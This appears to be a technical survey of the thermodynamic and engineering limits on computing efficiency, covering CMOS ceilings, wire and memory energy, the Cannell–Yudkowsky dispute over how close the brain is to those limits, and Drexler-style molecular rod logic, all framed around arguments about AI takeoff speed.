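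When every quantity is set to the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, transistors and wires each use about 5e-17 joules per operation. Ho and colleagues drew random values from the ranges many times and obtained a typical efficiency ceiling of 4.7e15 FLOP per joule at 4 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. They put the remaining room for improvement at 50 to 1,000 times.

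The figure of 200 compares this ceiling with the H100 at 16 bits, not with the 4-bit baseline of 1e13. The comparison divides the ceiling by 16, on the assumption that the energy of an operation rises with the square of the number of bits. Applying the same rule to the 2026 Rubin figures leaves room for a gain of about 180 times at 16 bits, 170 at 8 bits and 340 at 4 bits. "About 2 orders of magnitude" is therefore still roughly right for the newer chips, although 2.2 to 2.5 would be closer.

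This is close to the 240-fold gain in the worked example, but the match is partly luck, because the example ignores wires and uses a different precision. Both calculations assume digital logic that throws away the energy of each bit. Frank reaches a similar conclusion without a numerical model. He argues that no irreversible technology can ever be much better than the best CMOS, because thermal noise and erasure affect all such technologies in much the same way.

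A 200-fold gain would still be large. Rahman reports in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the efficiency of leading AI chips doubles about every two years. At 40% a year, ordinary progress would take about 16 years to produce a 200-fold gain. A superintelligence that achieved this within months would have made a hardware leap while still using CMOS.

### The cost of moving data

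Moving a bit requires no energy under Landauer's argument, because a bit can be moved without erasing anything. Present circuits use energy to move bits because they charge the wires.

Making wires thinner barely improves efficiency. A wire's capacitance per unit length depends on the ratio between its width and its distance from neighbouring conductors, so it stays the same when both shrink together. Miller gives about 1.5 picofarads per centimetre for a coaxial cable one centimetre thick and about 2 for chip wires spaced 80 nanometres apart.

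One millimetre of chip wire thus has a capacitance of 0.2 picofarads. Charging and discharging it at 0.8 volts takes 0.2 × 0.8², or about 130 femtojoules. In a random stream of bits, the wire goes through this cycle once every four bits on average, so it uses 32 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. For a 10-millimetre line across a chip, Miller gives 600 femtojoules per bit, or 60 per millimetre, based on projections for 2017. At that rate, moving an 8-bit number one millimetre takes 480 femtojoules, about three times what the Maia 200 uses for an 8-bit operation.

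Wires also limit the gains from better transistors. 100 kT is enough energy to charge and discharge about 3 nanometres of wire at 0.8 volts, or about 200 nanometres at 0.1 volts. The worked example therefore requires a much lower voltage and extremely short wires for nearly every connection. Miller cites an estimate that, in current chips, charging a wire only about three transistor widths long takes as much energy as switching a gate. *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (2026) likewise reports that the wires in advanced chips routinely use more energy than the gates. If wires use half of a chip's energy, transistors that used none would only double its efficiency.

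Fetching data from memory on a separate chip takes far more energy. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (Lee and Bruck, 2026) compares two generations of chip technology. The energy of a 32-bit operation fell from 3.7 to 1.31 picojoules, while the energy to fetch 64 bits from ordinary external memory stayed at about 1,300 picojoules. High-bandwidth memory, which AI accelerators use, reduces the energy of that fetch to between 250 and 450 picojoules. That is 31 to 56 picojoules for an 8-bit number, as much energy as 200 to 370 operations on the Maia 200.

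Designers can shorten the distance between memory and processor by stacking memory on top of the processor or putting arithmetic circuits inside the memory. Halving the length of a simple wire halves the energy it uses, and shortening a long link saves more because long links also need amplifiers and other circuits. Results so far vary with the program. Lee and Bruck report that the company UPMEM claimed a 20-fold gain in power efficiency for its processors inside memory chips. An independent evaluation found that energy use fell by 11 to 20% on some database operations and rose by 58% on others.

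An optical link doesn't have to charge the line, only the detector at the far end and the transistor attached to it. In one of Miller's examples, about 200 attojoules of light produce the 0.8 volts needed to switch a gate, and this energy hardly depends on the length of the link. But the circuits that time and combine the signals use about 2 picojoules per bit, so designers would have to eliminate these circuits too to keep most of the saving. Miller's target is 10 femtojoules per bit over distances from one centimetre to ten metres, where present links use picojoules. Reaching it would cut the energy used for communication between chips by a factor of at least a hundred, although 10 femtojoules is still about 3.5 million times the Landauer limit. It would do little to reduce the energy used by the short wires between neighbouring gates.

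### What the limit does not cover

Reversible logic is the main exception. Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for a computation that erases nothing, and Frank cites superconducting circuits that have already used less energy per device than the limit for erasing a bit. He knows of no argument from fundamental physics for a minimum, but he describes the engineering as very hard. Ho and colleagues exclude reversible circuits, optical links and in-memory computing from their estimate. Their efficiency ceiling could therefore be correct for CMOS but too low for computers in general.

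The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, so it is 75 times lower at 4 kelvin than at 300. But a refrigerator has to remove the chip's heat, and even a perfect one needs 74 joules of work to move one joule from 4 kelvin to a room at 300. The total is then 75 joules for every joule of heat from the chip, which exactly cancels the gain, and real refrigerators need more work. Cooling can still save energy overall for devices that lose much less energy when cold for other reasons, such as superconductors, which have no electrical resistance. Running cold would also help a computer that could release its heat directly into very cold surroundings, such as deep space.

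The limit also does not restrict how many operations a task needs. A better algorithm may reach the same answer with a small fraction of the arithmetic.

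## The dispute over whether the brain is near the limit

Writers on takeoff use the human brain to judge how much computing hardware can still improve. If evolution left the brain far short of the physical limits, a capable designer should be able to find a much better substrate. The engineer Jacob Cannell set out the consequences for takeoff in *Brain Efficiency* (2022). If the brain is six orders of magnitude short of the limits, chips could keep improving for perhaps two decades after matching it, and a self-improving AI might compress those decades into a hard takeoff. If the brain is already close to the limits, ordinary hardware would have made most of its possible improvement by the time it matched the brain, and takeoff would be slower.

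### Half a million times

In late 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit at its temperature. Cannell quotes the passage in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023). Yudkowsky pointed to how nerves carry signals. As a signal travels along a nerve fibre, ions (charged atoms) flow through the membrane, and the cell has to pump thousands of them back across each stretch before it can fire again. He contrasted this with ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes the cell's fuel and may be close to 100% efficient. The enzyme is more than 1.5 billion years old, and evolution has had much less time to work on large brains.

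The passage gives no derivation, but figures from *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, also by Cannell, show what the number implies. Cannell assumes that the brain uses 10 watts to perform about 1e14 operations per second at its synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another.

- Each operation uses 10 ÷ 1e14 = 1e-13 joules, or 100 femtojoules.
- At body temperature the Landauer limit is about 3e-21 joules, so this energy could pay for 34 million bit erasures.
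- A machine 500,000 times more efficient would have enough for about 67.

On these assumptions, Yudkowsky's figure is correct if some machine could do a synapse's work with about 70 erasures, each using almost the minimum energy. Conventional logic needs about 1,000 erasures for an 8-bit operation, so such a machine would have to do most of its arithmetic reversibly.

### Cannell's energy budget

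Cannell starts from what a synapse computes. An artificial neural network multiplies each input by a stored number, called a weight, and adds up the results. He thinks a synapse does much the same in analog form, using the number of ions that cross a membrane to represent a quantity. Because each ion behaves partly at random, a precise result takes many of them. The precision in bits is roughly

log₂ N − ½ log₂ (2πe × N × p × (1 − p))

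where N is the number of ions or other charge carriers and p is the chance that any one of them goes wrong. The first term is the information in a perfect count, and the second is what noise removes. Cannell puts p at 0.06 or more for the brain's signals of about 70 millivolts. With 100,000 carriers the formula gives 16.6 − 8.3, or about 8 bits. At 0.1 electronvolts per carrier (an electronvolt is 1.6e-19 joules), one multiplication takes 10,000 electronvolts, and 1e14 of them per second take 0.16 watts. Cannell's own range is 0.1 to 1 watt.

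The result depends heavily on the choice of 8 bits, because each extra bit of precision quadruples the number of carriers. Cannell chose 8 bits partly because training a neural network seems to take 5 to 8 bits per weight. He also cites measurements of about 5 bits in real synapses, and at 5 bits the energy would be 64 times lower. He responds that precision varies between synapses and that the most precise ones account for most of the energy.

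Cannell estimates that the brain's wiring needs more energy than its synapses. He divides a wire into tiles about a nanometre long and assumes that a signal must use at least the energy of one reliable bit in each tile. That comes to about 1e-19 joules per bit per nanometre, or 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, which is close to what real chip wires use. At an average of 10 bits per second, he gets about 1 watt for all the brain's nerve fibres, which implies a total length of a million kilometres. Wires and synapses together then need between 1 and 2 of the 10 watts that the brain uses. Cannell concludes that the brain is within an order of magnitude or so of the limit for a computer of its size and layout.

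He supported his view by comparing the brain with graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI). He estimated that in 2021 GPUs were only one or two orders of magnitude from their own limits, yet used about 300 watts to match the arithmetic that a brain does on 10 watts. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* asks why chips would be nearing their limits while still less efficient than the brain, if the brain is a million times less efficient than physics allows.

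This last argument mixes two limits. Chips are approaching the efficiency limit for CMOS, which is far below the limit for an ideal machine. Brains and chips both charge and discharge their wires, so both could stop improving well short of the ideal limit.

### The physical objections

The LessWrong writer DaemonicSigil replied within days in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). One objection concerned the energy needed for a reliable bit, which Cannell had put at up to 1 electronvolt, about 50 times the Landauer minimum. DaemonicSigil pointed out that a machine can recover most of the energy it puts into the barrier that protects a bit. The bead experiment supports this, but only for erasures that took many seconds. Cannell replied that every conventional computer dissipates all of the bit's energy.

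DaemonicSigil also saw no reason to multiply in analog form. A digital machine that erased only its two 8-bit inputs would need about 0.32 electronvolts, roughly 30,000 times less than the analog figure. Cannell called this nonsense because it ignored the gates and wires of any multiplier that people know how to build. The table gives the competing figures in common units.

| Estimate | Energy per synaptic operation | Power at 1e14 operations per second |
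|---|---|---|
| The brain as it is | 1e-13 J | 10 W |
| Nerve wiring, on Cannell's model | 1e-14 J | 1 W |
| Analog multiplication with 100,000 carriers | 1.6e-15 J | 0.16 W |
| Yudkowsky's limit | 2e-19 J | 20 microwatts |
| DaemonicSigil's digital minimum | 5e-20 J | 5 microwatts |

The third and fourth rows differ by nearly four orders of magnitude. Cannell's figures are for machines that lose the energy of every signal, while the bottom two rows are for machines that recover nearly all of it.

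The tile model of wires fared worst, since moving a bit has no minimum cost. DaemonicSigil's example was a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance for nothing. The physicist Steven Byrnes examined chip wires in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire could carry a readable signal at about 0.7 millivolts, some 20 times the thermal noise. Wire losses rise with the square of the voltage, so chips spend about 500,000 times more on their wires than they would at the lower voltage. (The match with Yudkowsky's number is a coincidence.)

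To get that saving, engineers would have to put a tiny voltage converter at each transistor or find a switch that works at about a millivolt. Byrnes thought this very hard but not impossible, and he did not expect it soon. His account also explains why Cannell's figure is close to the figure for real chips. Designers run the wires at the same voltage as the transistors, and charging a wire to half a volt happens to take about as much energy as the tile model predicts.

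Ordinary cables provide a direct test of Cannell's model. In a comment that *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reproduces, a participant called spxtr calculated the losses in 100 metres of rigid coaxial cable. With an input of one watt, the cable loses 0.9 watts as heat and can in theory carry 160 billion bits per second. That is about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 200 times below the lowest value in Cannell's model. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* had already raised office network cable, which carries 10 billion bits per second each way over 100 metres and uses 2 to 5 watts at each end. That is 2 to 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, including the electronics. These examples refute Cannell's figure as a law of physics, but not as a description of today's chips, because nobody could run such cables between neighbouring gates.

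Cannell's argument about heat also failed. He had used the formula for an object that loses heat only by radiation to calculate that a brain shrunk tenfold at the same power would reach about 1,180 kelvin. But blood cools the brain and heat sinks cool chips, as a participant in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023) objected. Cannell answered that he had meant the formula as a starting point, and others in the thread noted that he did not consider the heat argument central.

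### What a synapse does for its energy

Another participant in the prize thread doubted that the brain could be within a factor of 1,000 of the limit. Each signal across a synapse releases about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules, which the cell must later collect, and moves thousands of ions, which it must pump back. Every one of these steps is irreversible. Cannell agreed that this would be wasteful for a device that did only a one-bit AND, but replied that a synapse stores a weight, multiplies by it, updates it and amplifies the signal.

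The answer depends on how much of this work thinking requires. One critic in the thread argued that Cannell had estimated the computation needed to model a synapse, which may be far more than the synapse contributes to thought. A commenter on the award post similarly argued that a count of synaptic operations doesn't correspond to any measurable output, unlike a machine's FLOP per second, which is exactly how many pairs of numbers the machine can add or multiply each second.

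Estimates of the brain's energy per operation are uncertain for the same reason. Cannell treats 1e14 synaptic operations as equivalent to perhaps 1e16 FLOP on a chip, because a chip also carries out the multiplications that silent neurons skip. The brain uses 100 femtojoules per synaptic operation, or 1 femtojoule per equivalent FLOP. Reliable conventional logic at its limit would use about 0.4 femtojoules, so the brain uses about 240 times that much by the first measure and about 2.5 times by the second.

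Recent work on metabolism also complicates estimates of how much energy the brain uses for computation. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think* (2025) reports a review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and colleagues, who concluded that the brain uses only 5% more energy during effortful tasks than at rest. On a 10-watt budget, a hard task adds about half a watt. The resting brain is still active, but some of its energy goes to keeping the body alive, and dividing all 10 watts by the number of synaptic signals counts that energy as computation.

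Physicists whom the grantmaker Open Philanthropy consulted in 2020 doubted Cannell's conclusion. Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near the Landauer limit (*Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*, 2020). He gave the example of the nerve signal that makes a leg kick, which uses far more energy than such a simple message requires. David Wolpert also expected signalling along nerve fibres to be very far from the limit, although he had found ribosomes to be very efficient at building proteins (*A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020). Both gave expert judgement without a detailed energy budget, but the ribosome example weakens any inference from efficient cells to efficient brains.

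### "For conventional computation"

Much of the disagreement came from a missing qualifier. Cannell often wrote that the brain is near the thermodynamic limits for computation. Byrnes argued that this was shorthand for the weaker claim that the brain is near the best possible unless somebody makes progress on reversible computing. Cannell accepted that he should say "limits for conventional computation" and agreed that reversible computers could eventually be more efficient, though he doubted that they would be practical. In a comment on *Brain Efficiency*, he conceded that a signal need not use one electron for every nanometre of wire, but he thought that using fewer would require a higher voltage.

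Cannell did not accept that the qualifier weakened his case against a hard takeoff. He compared his position to that of a physicist, who can show that a planned bomb test won't ignite the atmosphere without having to show that no future technology ever could. This is a reasonable argument against a scenario in which an AI on ordinary GPUs becomes vastly more capable by rewriting its own code. But the claimed hardware leap would involve unconventional computers, which his calculation leaves out.

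*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* offers two readings of Yudkowsky's claim. He may have meant that somebody could build a mind as capable as a brain using a millionth of the energy, without serious losses in size, speed or anything else. Cannell thought he more likely meant this, and that it was false. Or Yudkowsky may have meant how far the brain is from the limit for reversible machines, which Cannell accepted but thought irrelevant to practical hardware. Yudkowsky's words refer to the thermodynamic limit, which supports the second reading. But his conclusion that an AI could be much more efficient than a brain requires the first claim to be at least partly true.

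Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who announced the prize contest in April 2023, said at the time that he could not assess the analysis himself, so the results do not settle the dispute. He chose winners for new and substantive technical arguments. In July he awarded $150 each to DaemonicSigil, Byrnes, spxtr and Ege Erdil, who co-wrote Epoch AI's CMOS estimate. Cannell contributed some of the prize money. Gietelink Oldenziel, who had once given a talk on Cannell's views, wrote in the award post that he was now "much more skeptical" and that the tile model was probably invalid, though he still valued the discussion of design trade-offs.

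### A brain the size of a factory

Oliver Habryka questioned whether the dispute mattered. In a comment on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he argued that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory and run it on the output of a power station. A machine does not have to fit inside a skull or run on the energy a person gets from food.

Cannell's own numbers support much of this. In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, he estimated that a thousand human-level AIs could run on about a thousand GPUs and a megawatt if people knew the right algorithms. Each AI would use 1 kilowatt, a hundred times what a brain uses. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost 10 cents an hour, and a 100-megawatt site could power 100,000 of them. *Brain Efficiency* also estimates that a brain-like machine running a million times faster would need 10 megawatts. Cannell objected that so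 much heat in so small a volume would make the machine hotter than the surface of the sun. A factory could spread the heat out, but the longer wires would slow the signals.

Cannell responded by asking what superintelligence Habryka had in mind that would not already be the size of a factory. He also shifted his argument from energy limits to production limits. NVIDIA made only a few hundred thousand high-end GPUs a year in 2023, and he thought that even a tenfold increase would take time. Limited production is a serious obstacle to a hard takeoff, but it doesn't depend on how efficient the brain is.

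### What the brain can show about new substrates

Newer chips have changed the comparison that Cannell relied on. At the Maia 200's peak 8-bit rate, 1e14 operations per second would take about 15 watts, close to the brain's 10. Chips remain far behind on memory. Fetching a separate 8-bit weight for each operation from high-bandwidth memory would take another 3,000 to 6,000 watts. A chip that runs many copies of a model together can avoid most of this power use by reusing each weight it fetches, but a chip that runs one copy can avoid much less. The brain keeps each weight in the synapse that uses it. Cannell was right that this arrangement is valuable, and engineers can imitate it in silicon.

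Even if the brain were as efficient as anything made of cells can be, that would be little evidence about the limits of more exotic hardware, such as superconducting or optical computers. Evolution had to build the brain from cells that grow, repair themselves and live on food. As Cannell himself remarked, human technology can use rare elements and high-energy manufacturing that cells cannot.

Even if the brain is inefficient, better substrates could still be hard to find. On Cannell's lower count of operations, the brain and the best chips of 2026 both perform about 1e13 operations per joule, so they are equally far from the ideal limit. Chip designers have known about that limit for decades and have had strong commercial reasons to approach it. Yudkowsky's factor of half a million allows for large improvements in principle, but most of that improvement is possible only for machines that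 recover the energy of their signals.

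## Computers made of molecular machinery

A computer that recovers the energy of its signals can be mechanical. In *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book on molecular machinery, Drexler presented a design called rod logic, in which the signals are the movements of solid rods about a nanometre wide. It is the most detailed version of the nanocomputers in the classic takeoff arguments.

### How rod logic works

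Each rod slides lengthwise between two positions, one for 0 and one for 1. The rods cross at right angles inside a solid housing and carry knobs at the crossings. Depending on where a rod sits, its knob either blocks a knob on the crossing rod or lets it pass. Freitas (1999) explains in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* that this blocking is the basis of every logical operation in the design.

In a NAND gate, two input rods can cross one output rod, with the knobs placed so that each input rod blocks the output rod when the input is 0 but not when it is 1. One cycle has four steps.

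1. A mechanical clock, which drives many gates at once, moves the input rods. Each one slides to 1 or stays at 0.
2. The clock pulls on the output rod through a spring. If both inputs are 1, the rod slides. If either is 0, a knob holds the rod back and the spring stretches instead.
3. The output rod now blocks or releases the rods of the next stage.
4. The clock lets the output rod return and then the input rods. The springs give back most of their energy, and a flywheel stores it for the next cycle.

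The output rod moves only when both inputs are 1, so counting a moved rod as 0 and a blocked rod as 1 gives a NAND gate. Signals do not weaken from gate to gate, because a small force can put an input rod in place, and the rod can then resist a much larger force.

The rods return in reverse order while the inputs are still in place, so the gate itself erases nothing. Erasure happens in the registers, which hold bits between calculations. A register has a ball in a channel with a movable barrier across the middle, much like the bead memory that Bérut and colleagues tested. The machine clears it similarly, but with a spring-loaded rod that pushes the ball to the 0 end. Clearing a bit this way turns about kT ln 2 of work into heat. To write a 1, an input rod pushes the ball back against the spring before the barrier rises, and the machine can later recover the energy used in that push.

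### Drexler's numbers

Freitas summarises a benchmark processor with a million gates and 10,000 registers in a cube 400 nanometres wide. It runs at 1 gigahertz and performs about a billion instructions per second on 60 nanowatts. That is 1.7e16 instructions per joule, which Freitas rounds to 1e16.

Each gate loses 1.3e-23 joules per cycle, about 220 times less than the Landauer limit for erasing a bit. The million gates, which do not erase information, together use 13 nanowatts. Erasing the contents of all 10,000 registers once per cycle would take at least 29 nanowatts, more than the gates use.

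Estimates of the energy per gate varied. In *Energy dissipation per gate operation of 10\*\*-24 joules*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle (1989) had estimated that rod logic would use about 1e-21 joules per operation, nearly 80 times more. The opening list of claims in *Nanosystems*, quoted by Rintamaki (2024) in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, gives only an upper bound of 1e-21 joules per gate. A million gates at that bound would allow 1e15 instructions per joule, so the list's claim of 1e16 depends on the lower figure.

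In 1992, rod logic was supposed to execute a billion times as many instructions per joule as silicon chips. Intel's 486DX2, a new desktop processor that year, ran roughly 50 million instructions per second on about 5 watts, or 1e7 per joule. The best chips of 2026 perform about 1e13 operations per joule at 4-bit precision, which seems to reduce rod logic's claimed advantage to a factor of 1,000.

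An instruction and a low-precision FLOP are different units. Drexler's processor uses a million gates to carry out general-purpose instructions, while an 8-bit operation needs only about 1,000. Chips made much of their progress by specialising in low-precision arithmetic, and a designer could specialise rod logic in the same way. By Drexler's figures, rod logic uses 6e-23 joules per gate per cycle, averaged over the whole processor, including its registers. A thousand gates would therefore use 6e-20 joules. An 8-bit operation on the Maia 200 uses 150 femtojoules, or 2.5 million times as much. If a rod-logic accelerator needed ten times as much circuitry as its arithmetic alone, as the H100 does, it would still be 250,000 times as efficient as the Maia 200.

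The design has no similar advantage in speed. Mechanical signals travel at about the speed of sound in the material, around 10 kilometres per second in diamond, and Freitas expected rods to need at least 50 picoseconds to switch. He thought electronic devices might switch a thousand to ten thousand times faster. Rod logic would therefore add little support to the argument that an AI could think in series much faster than a person.

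### Locks and balances

Rod logic needs springs, guides and surfaces that slide over one another. *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (Merkle, Freitas and colleagues, 2019) describes a computer made only of stiff bars, called links, and the joints on which they pivot. In a molecular version, the links could be carbon nanotubes and the joints could be single chemical bonds.

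The design starts from a parallelogram of four bars with its base fixed, so that the two side bars can lean over together. An extra side bar makes no difference if it has the same length and angle as the others. Otherwise it would have to swing through a different arc, and the mechanism jams.

A lock joins two of these parallelograms with a connecting bar. At rest, the connecting bar is parallel to all the side bars, and either parallelogram can lean. When one leans, it tilts the connecting bar, which stops the other from leaning. If upright means 0 and leaning means 1, the lock can be in the states (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), but never (1,1).

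A balance is a bar with a joint at each end and another in the middle. When something pushes the middle joint and a lock holds one end still, the other end moves. Locks and balances can therefore steer a push along one path or another, which is enough to build a NAND gate. Each bit has two links. For a bit A, link A₀ moves if A is 0 and link A₁ moves if A is 1.

1. All the links start at rest.
2. One link moves for input A and one for input B. Each jams one side of the locks that it controls.
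3. The clock pushes the middle of the main balance. The push passes through the end that is free to move and on to further balances, where the locks steer it again.
4. The push reaches the output lock. It moves the half that represents 0 if A and B are both 1, and the half that represents 1 in the other three cases.
5. The clock pulls back, and the output returns to rest.

A clock with four staggered phases separates each stage from the ones further along, so forces do not build up through a long chain of gates. Merkle and colleagues also show how to store a bit by passing it around a ring of cells, and how to build an adder.

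The molecular lock has 120,695 atoms and measures about 27 by 32 by 7 nanometres, nearly 400 times the volume of a complete rod-logic gate.

### The claimed friction

Merkle and colleagues estimate that each joint loses 2.4e-27 joules per operation at 100 megahertz, a tenth of the clock rate in Drexler's benchmark. A whole lock has several joints and would lose about ten times as much, 2.4e-26 joules. If each gate operation lost this much and an 8-bit FLOP took 1,000 gate operations, a computer with no losses other than friction could perform about 4e22 FLOP per joule, six billion times the Maia 200's figure.

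This is more than a thousand times the limit of 3e19 that Davidson and colleagues calculated for irreversible computing. Friction in a whole 8-bit operation would produce less than a hundredth of the heat from erasing one bit. Erasing even ten bits per operation would bring the machine back down to that limit.

The figure therefore applies only to reversible operation, as Merkle and colleagues acknowledge. They include a design for a reversible gate, and their machine can run backwards if its clock does. They add that the number of operations per joule could grow without limit as the clock slows, because friction falls in proportion to speed. But friction could never reach zero at a useful speed. Earley (2022) proves in *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* that any computer in thermal contact with its surroundings must release some heat, even if it erases no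 information.

The friction estimate comes from a simulation of one joint in *Evaluating the Friction of Rotary Joints in Molecular Machines* (Hogg, Moses and Allis, 2017). The joint was a rotor held by two single bonds inside a stiff diamondoid housing, in a vacuum at 300 kelvin. The program calculated the forces between atoms and moved each atom accordingly in tiny time steps. The rotor had so little friction that simulating it until it slowed down would have taken too much computing time, so Hogg and colleagues measured random changes in its rotation instead. The atomic collisions that cause these changes also cause the friction, so the size of the changes can be used to calculate the friction.

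They tested the method on one carbon nanotube turning inside another. The random changes gave a damping rate of 0.45 per nanosecond and the direct slowdown gave 0.40, each with an uncertainty of more than 40%. The nanotubes had 120 times as much drag as the single-bond joint, so the result depends strongly on the choice of bearing.

No experiment comes close to confirming the lower figure. Hogg and colleagues cite a measurement in which turning one bond in a crowded molecule on a surface took 5e-20 joules, about 20 million times the claimed loss per joint. That molecule was much harder to turn than the proposed joint, and a good mechanism could recover much of the energy, so the measurement gives only an upper bound. The simulation also left out the rest of the computer. Merkle and colleagues accept that the attached links could change the drag and that neighbouring joints could interfere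 with each other.

### Energy lost in starting and stopping

Mechanical computers may lose more energy from starting and stopping their parts than from friction. Seet and colleagues point out that the moving parts in earlier mechanical designs carry much more kinetic energy than kT at practical clock speeds. The machine has to recover this energy each cycle, when the parts stop.

Merkle and colleagues conservatively assume that half of a lock's mass swings back and forth by 10 nanometres at 100 megahertz. Its top speed is then 6.3 metres per second and its kinetic energy 1.8e-20 joules, or about 4 kT. This is over 700,000 times the energy they claim is lost to friction, so the machine would have to recover almost all of the kinetic energy for friction to remain the main loss.

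The Q factor measures how well an oscillating part keeps its energy. A part with a Q of 10,000 loses about 0.06% of its energy in each cycle. Seet and colleagues cite values of 1,000 to 10,000 for the small vibrating arms of atomic force microscopes in a very good vacuum at these frequencies, and they expect logic gates to do considerably worse. Even at a Q of 10,000, the loss would be 1.1e-23 joules per cycle, about 500 times the friction estimate. At a Q of 1,000, it would be 1.1e-22 joules, still well below kT.

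### The argument from thermal noise

A critic writing as Muireall has made a more general argument against rod logic. Any mechanism that loses energy to the random motion of its atoms also receives random pushes from them, which is the principle Hogg and colleagues used. Drexler calculated how heat makes the rods vibrate along their length. Muireall argued that he left out the random motion of each rod as a whole, which might carry a rod about 0.7 nanometres in a cycle, roughly enough to cause an error.

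Defenders of the design replied that extra knobs limit how far each rod can travel. Pushing a knob through the solid that stops it would take about as much force as breaking a chemical bond, which heat alone rarely does. Muireall accepted that the rods would stay in place if the mechanism worked as described, but doubted it could do so with such low losses.

Rapidly squeezing even a perfect crystal turns some energy into heat, because it disturbs the thermal vibrations of the crystal's atoms. Muireall calculated that Drexler's figure for losses was about as low as this effect allows for a flawless block of diamond at the same frequency. The random forces implied by Drexler's figures were also only a few times the minimum that quantum mechanics sets for holding a rod so precisely. A machine full of separate rods that slide and collide should lose much more energy than a solid block. Muireall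 estimated the minimum loss at 100 to 1,000 times Drexler's figure.

This estimate is a strong reason to distrust the published figure, although nobody has measured a real machine. Larger and slower parts would be less sensitive to noise. Muireall agreed that such parts would eventually work but doubted that they could compete with transistors.

To make these estimates comparable, the table uses 1,000 gate operations per 8-bit FLOP for all of them, with no allowance for extra circuitry. The figures for links and joints are for reversible operation and include only the loss named.

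| Case | Energy per gate operation | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 200, measured by its peak rate | 1.5e-16 J | 6.7e12 |
| Conventional switching at 100 kT | 4.1e-19 J | 2.4e15 |
| Rod logic with Muireall's correction | 1.3e-21 to 1.3e-20 J | 8e16 to 8e17 |
| Rod logic on Drexler's figures | 6e-23 J | 1.7e19 |
| Links and joints, kinetic losses at a Q of 1,000 | 1.1e-22 J | 9e18 |
| Links and joints, friction only | 2.4e-26 J | 4e22 |

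Muireall's correction for noise removes most of the efficiency gain claimed for rod logic, but rod logic would still be 10,000 to 100,000 times more efficient than the Maia 200. The correction is a lower bound on the losses, so the true advantage could be much smaller. Even an additional hundredfold loss, however, would leave rod logic at least a hundred times more efficient than present chips.

### Heat, wear and damage

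Drexler's processor would produce about a megawatt of heat per cubic centimetre. His cooling design removes only a tenth of that, 100,000 watts per cubic centimetre, so working processors could fill at most about a tenth of a large computer's volume. Freitas describes coolant flowing through branching pipes at nearly the speed of sound. If the coolant were water that warmed by 50 °C, removing 100,000 watts would take about half a litre per second through each cubic centimetre.

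Muireall's correction would raise the processor's heat output by a factor of 20 to 200. Designers could respond by spreading the processors out or slowing the clock. Heat removal therefore limits how compact and fast the computer can be, but not how many operations it can perform per joule.

Another worry about friction at this scale is that small parts might stick together. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle reply that designers have considered this since 1959, when the physicist Richard Feynman suggested running tiny bearings without lubricant. Drexler later analysed how to shape bearings so that the attractions between their atoms largely cancel as the bearings turn.

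Merkle and colleagues also claim that molecular machines would have "zero wear". Ordinary surfaces wear because rubbing tears off small fragments. In a molecular joint the smallest fragment is an atom, and removing one requires breaking a strong bond. They calculate that the largest force needed to accelerate a lock's moving parts is about 3.6 piconewtons, while a carbon–carbon bond breaks at about 6,000 piconewtons. This makes gradual wear unlikely in normal operation, but a jammed part could be subject to far larger forces.

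Radiation would cause damage however well the joints worked. Natural background radiation deposits roughly a thousandth of a joule per kilogram each year. Freitas gives the benchmark processor a mass of 1e-16 kilograms. Each ionisation takes about 30 electronvolts, so radiation would ionise an atom in a given processor about once every 50 years. In a gram of these processors, there would be about 6,000 ionisations every second. Not all of them would break a bond, but a broken bond could disable a gate permanently. A large machine would need spare processors and a way to bypass broken ones.

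A single stray molecule in the wrong place could also block a rod or react with it. The usual solution is to seal the machinery in a vacuum, which would work only if the factory left almost nothing inside and the parts released nothing later. The published friction simulations assume such a clean interior, so they do not test whether anyone could achieve it.

### Simulated gates and real ones

Seet and colleagues tried to avoid the problem of kinetic energy by making the gates much smaller. In their 2022 simulation, rigid clusters of beads represent molecules. The largest beads have about the mass of adamantane, a cage-shaped hydrocarbon. A rotating external force acts as the clock, and random forces reproduce the effects of heat and air drag.

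Their NAND gate has a pair of hinged wings that link two input levers to an output lever. Slowing the clock reduced the work needed to operate the gate proportionally, as it should for a reversible machine. At 1.44 gigahertz, the gate made no errors in 120,000 runs at room temperature, and none at four times that absolute temperature. At six times room temperature, 1,788 kelvin, the worst error rate was about 2 in 10,000.

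A useful computer needs a far lower error rate than 120,000 runs can detect. If the error rate falls with temperature as it did for the bead in a laser trap, the result at 1,788 kelvin implies about 1e-22 errors per operation at room temperature. A machine performing 1e20 gate operations per second would then make an error about every 100 seconds. This estimate is encouraging, but it is an extrapolation over many orders of magnitude.

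Connecting the gates was harder. When Seet and colleagues fed the output of one gate straight into the next, the error rate at room temperature was 4.6% for two gates and 12.9% for three. Flexible parts passed the signal on imperfectly, and the second gate sometimes acted before the signal arrived. The team solved this by operating the gates in turn and strengthening the signal between them. A three-gate circuit that adds two bits then made no significant errors in 4,800 runs for each change of input, even at 596 kelvin.

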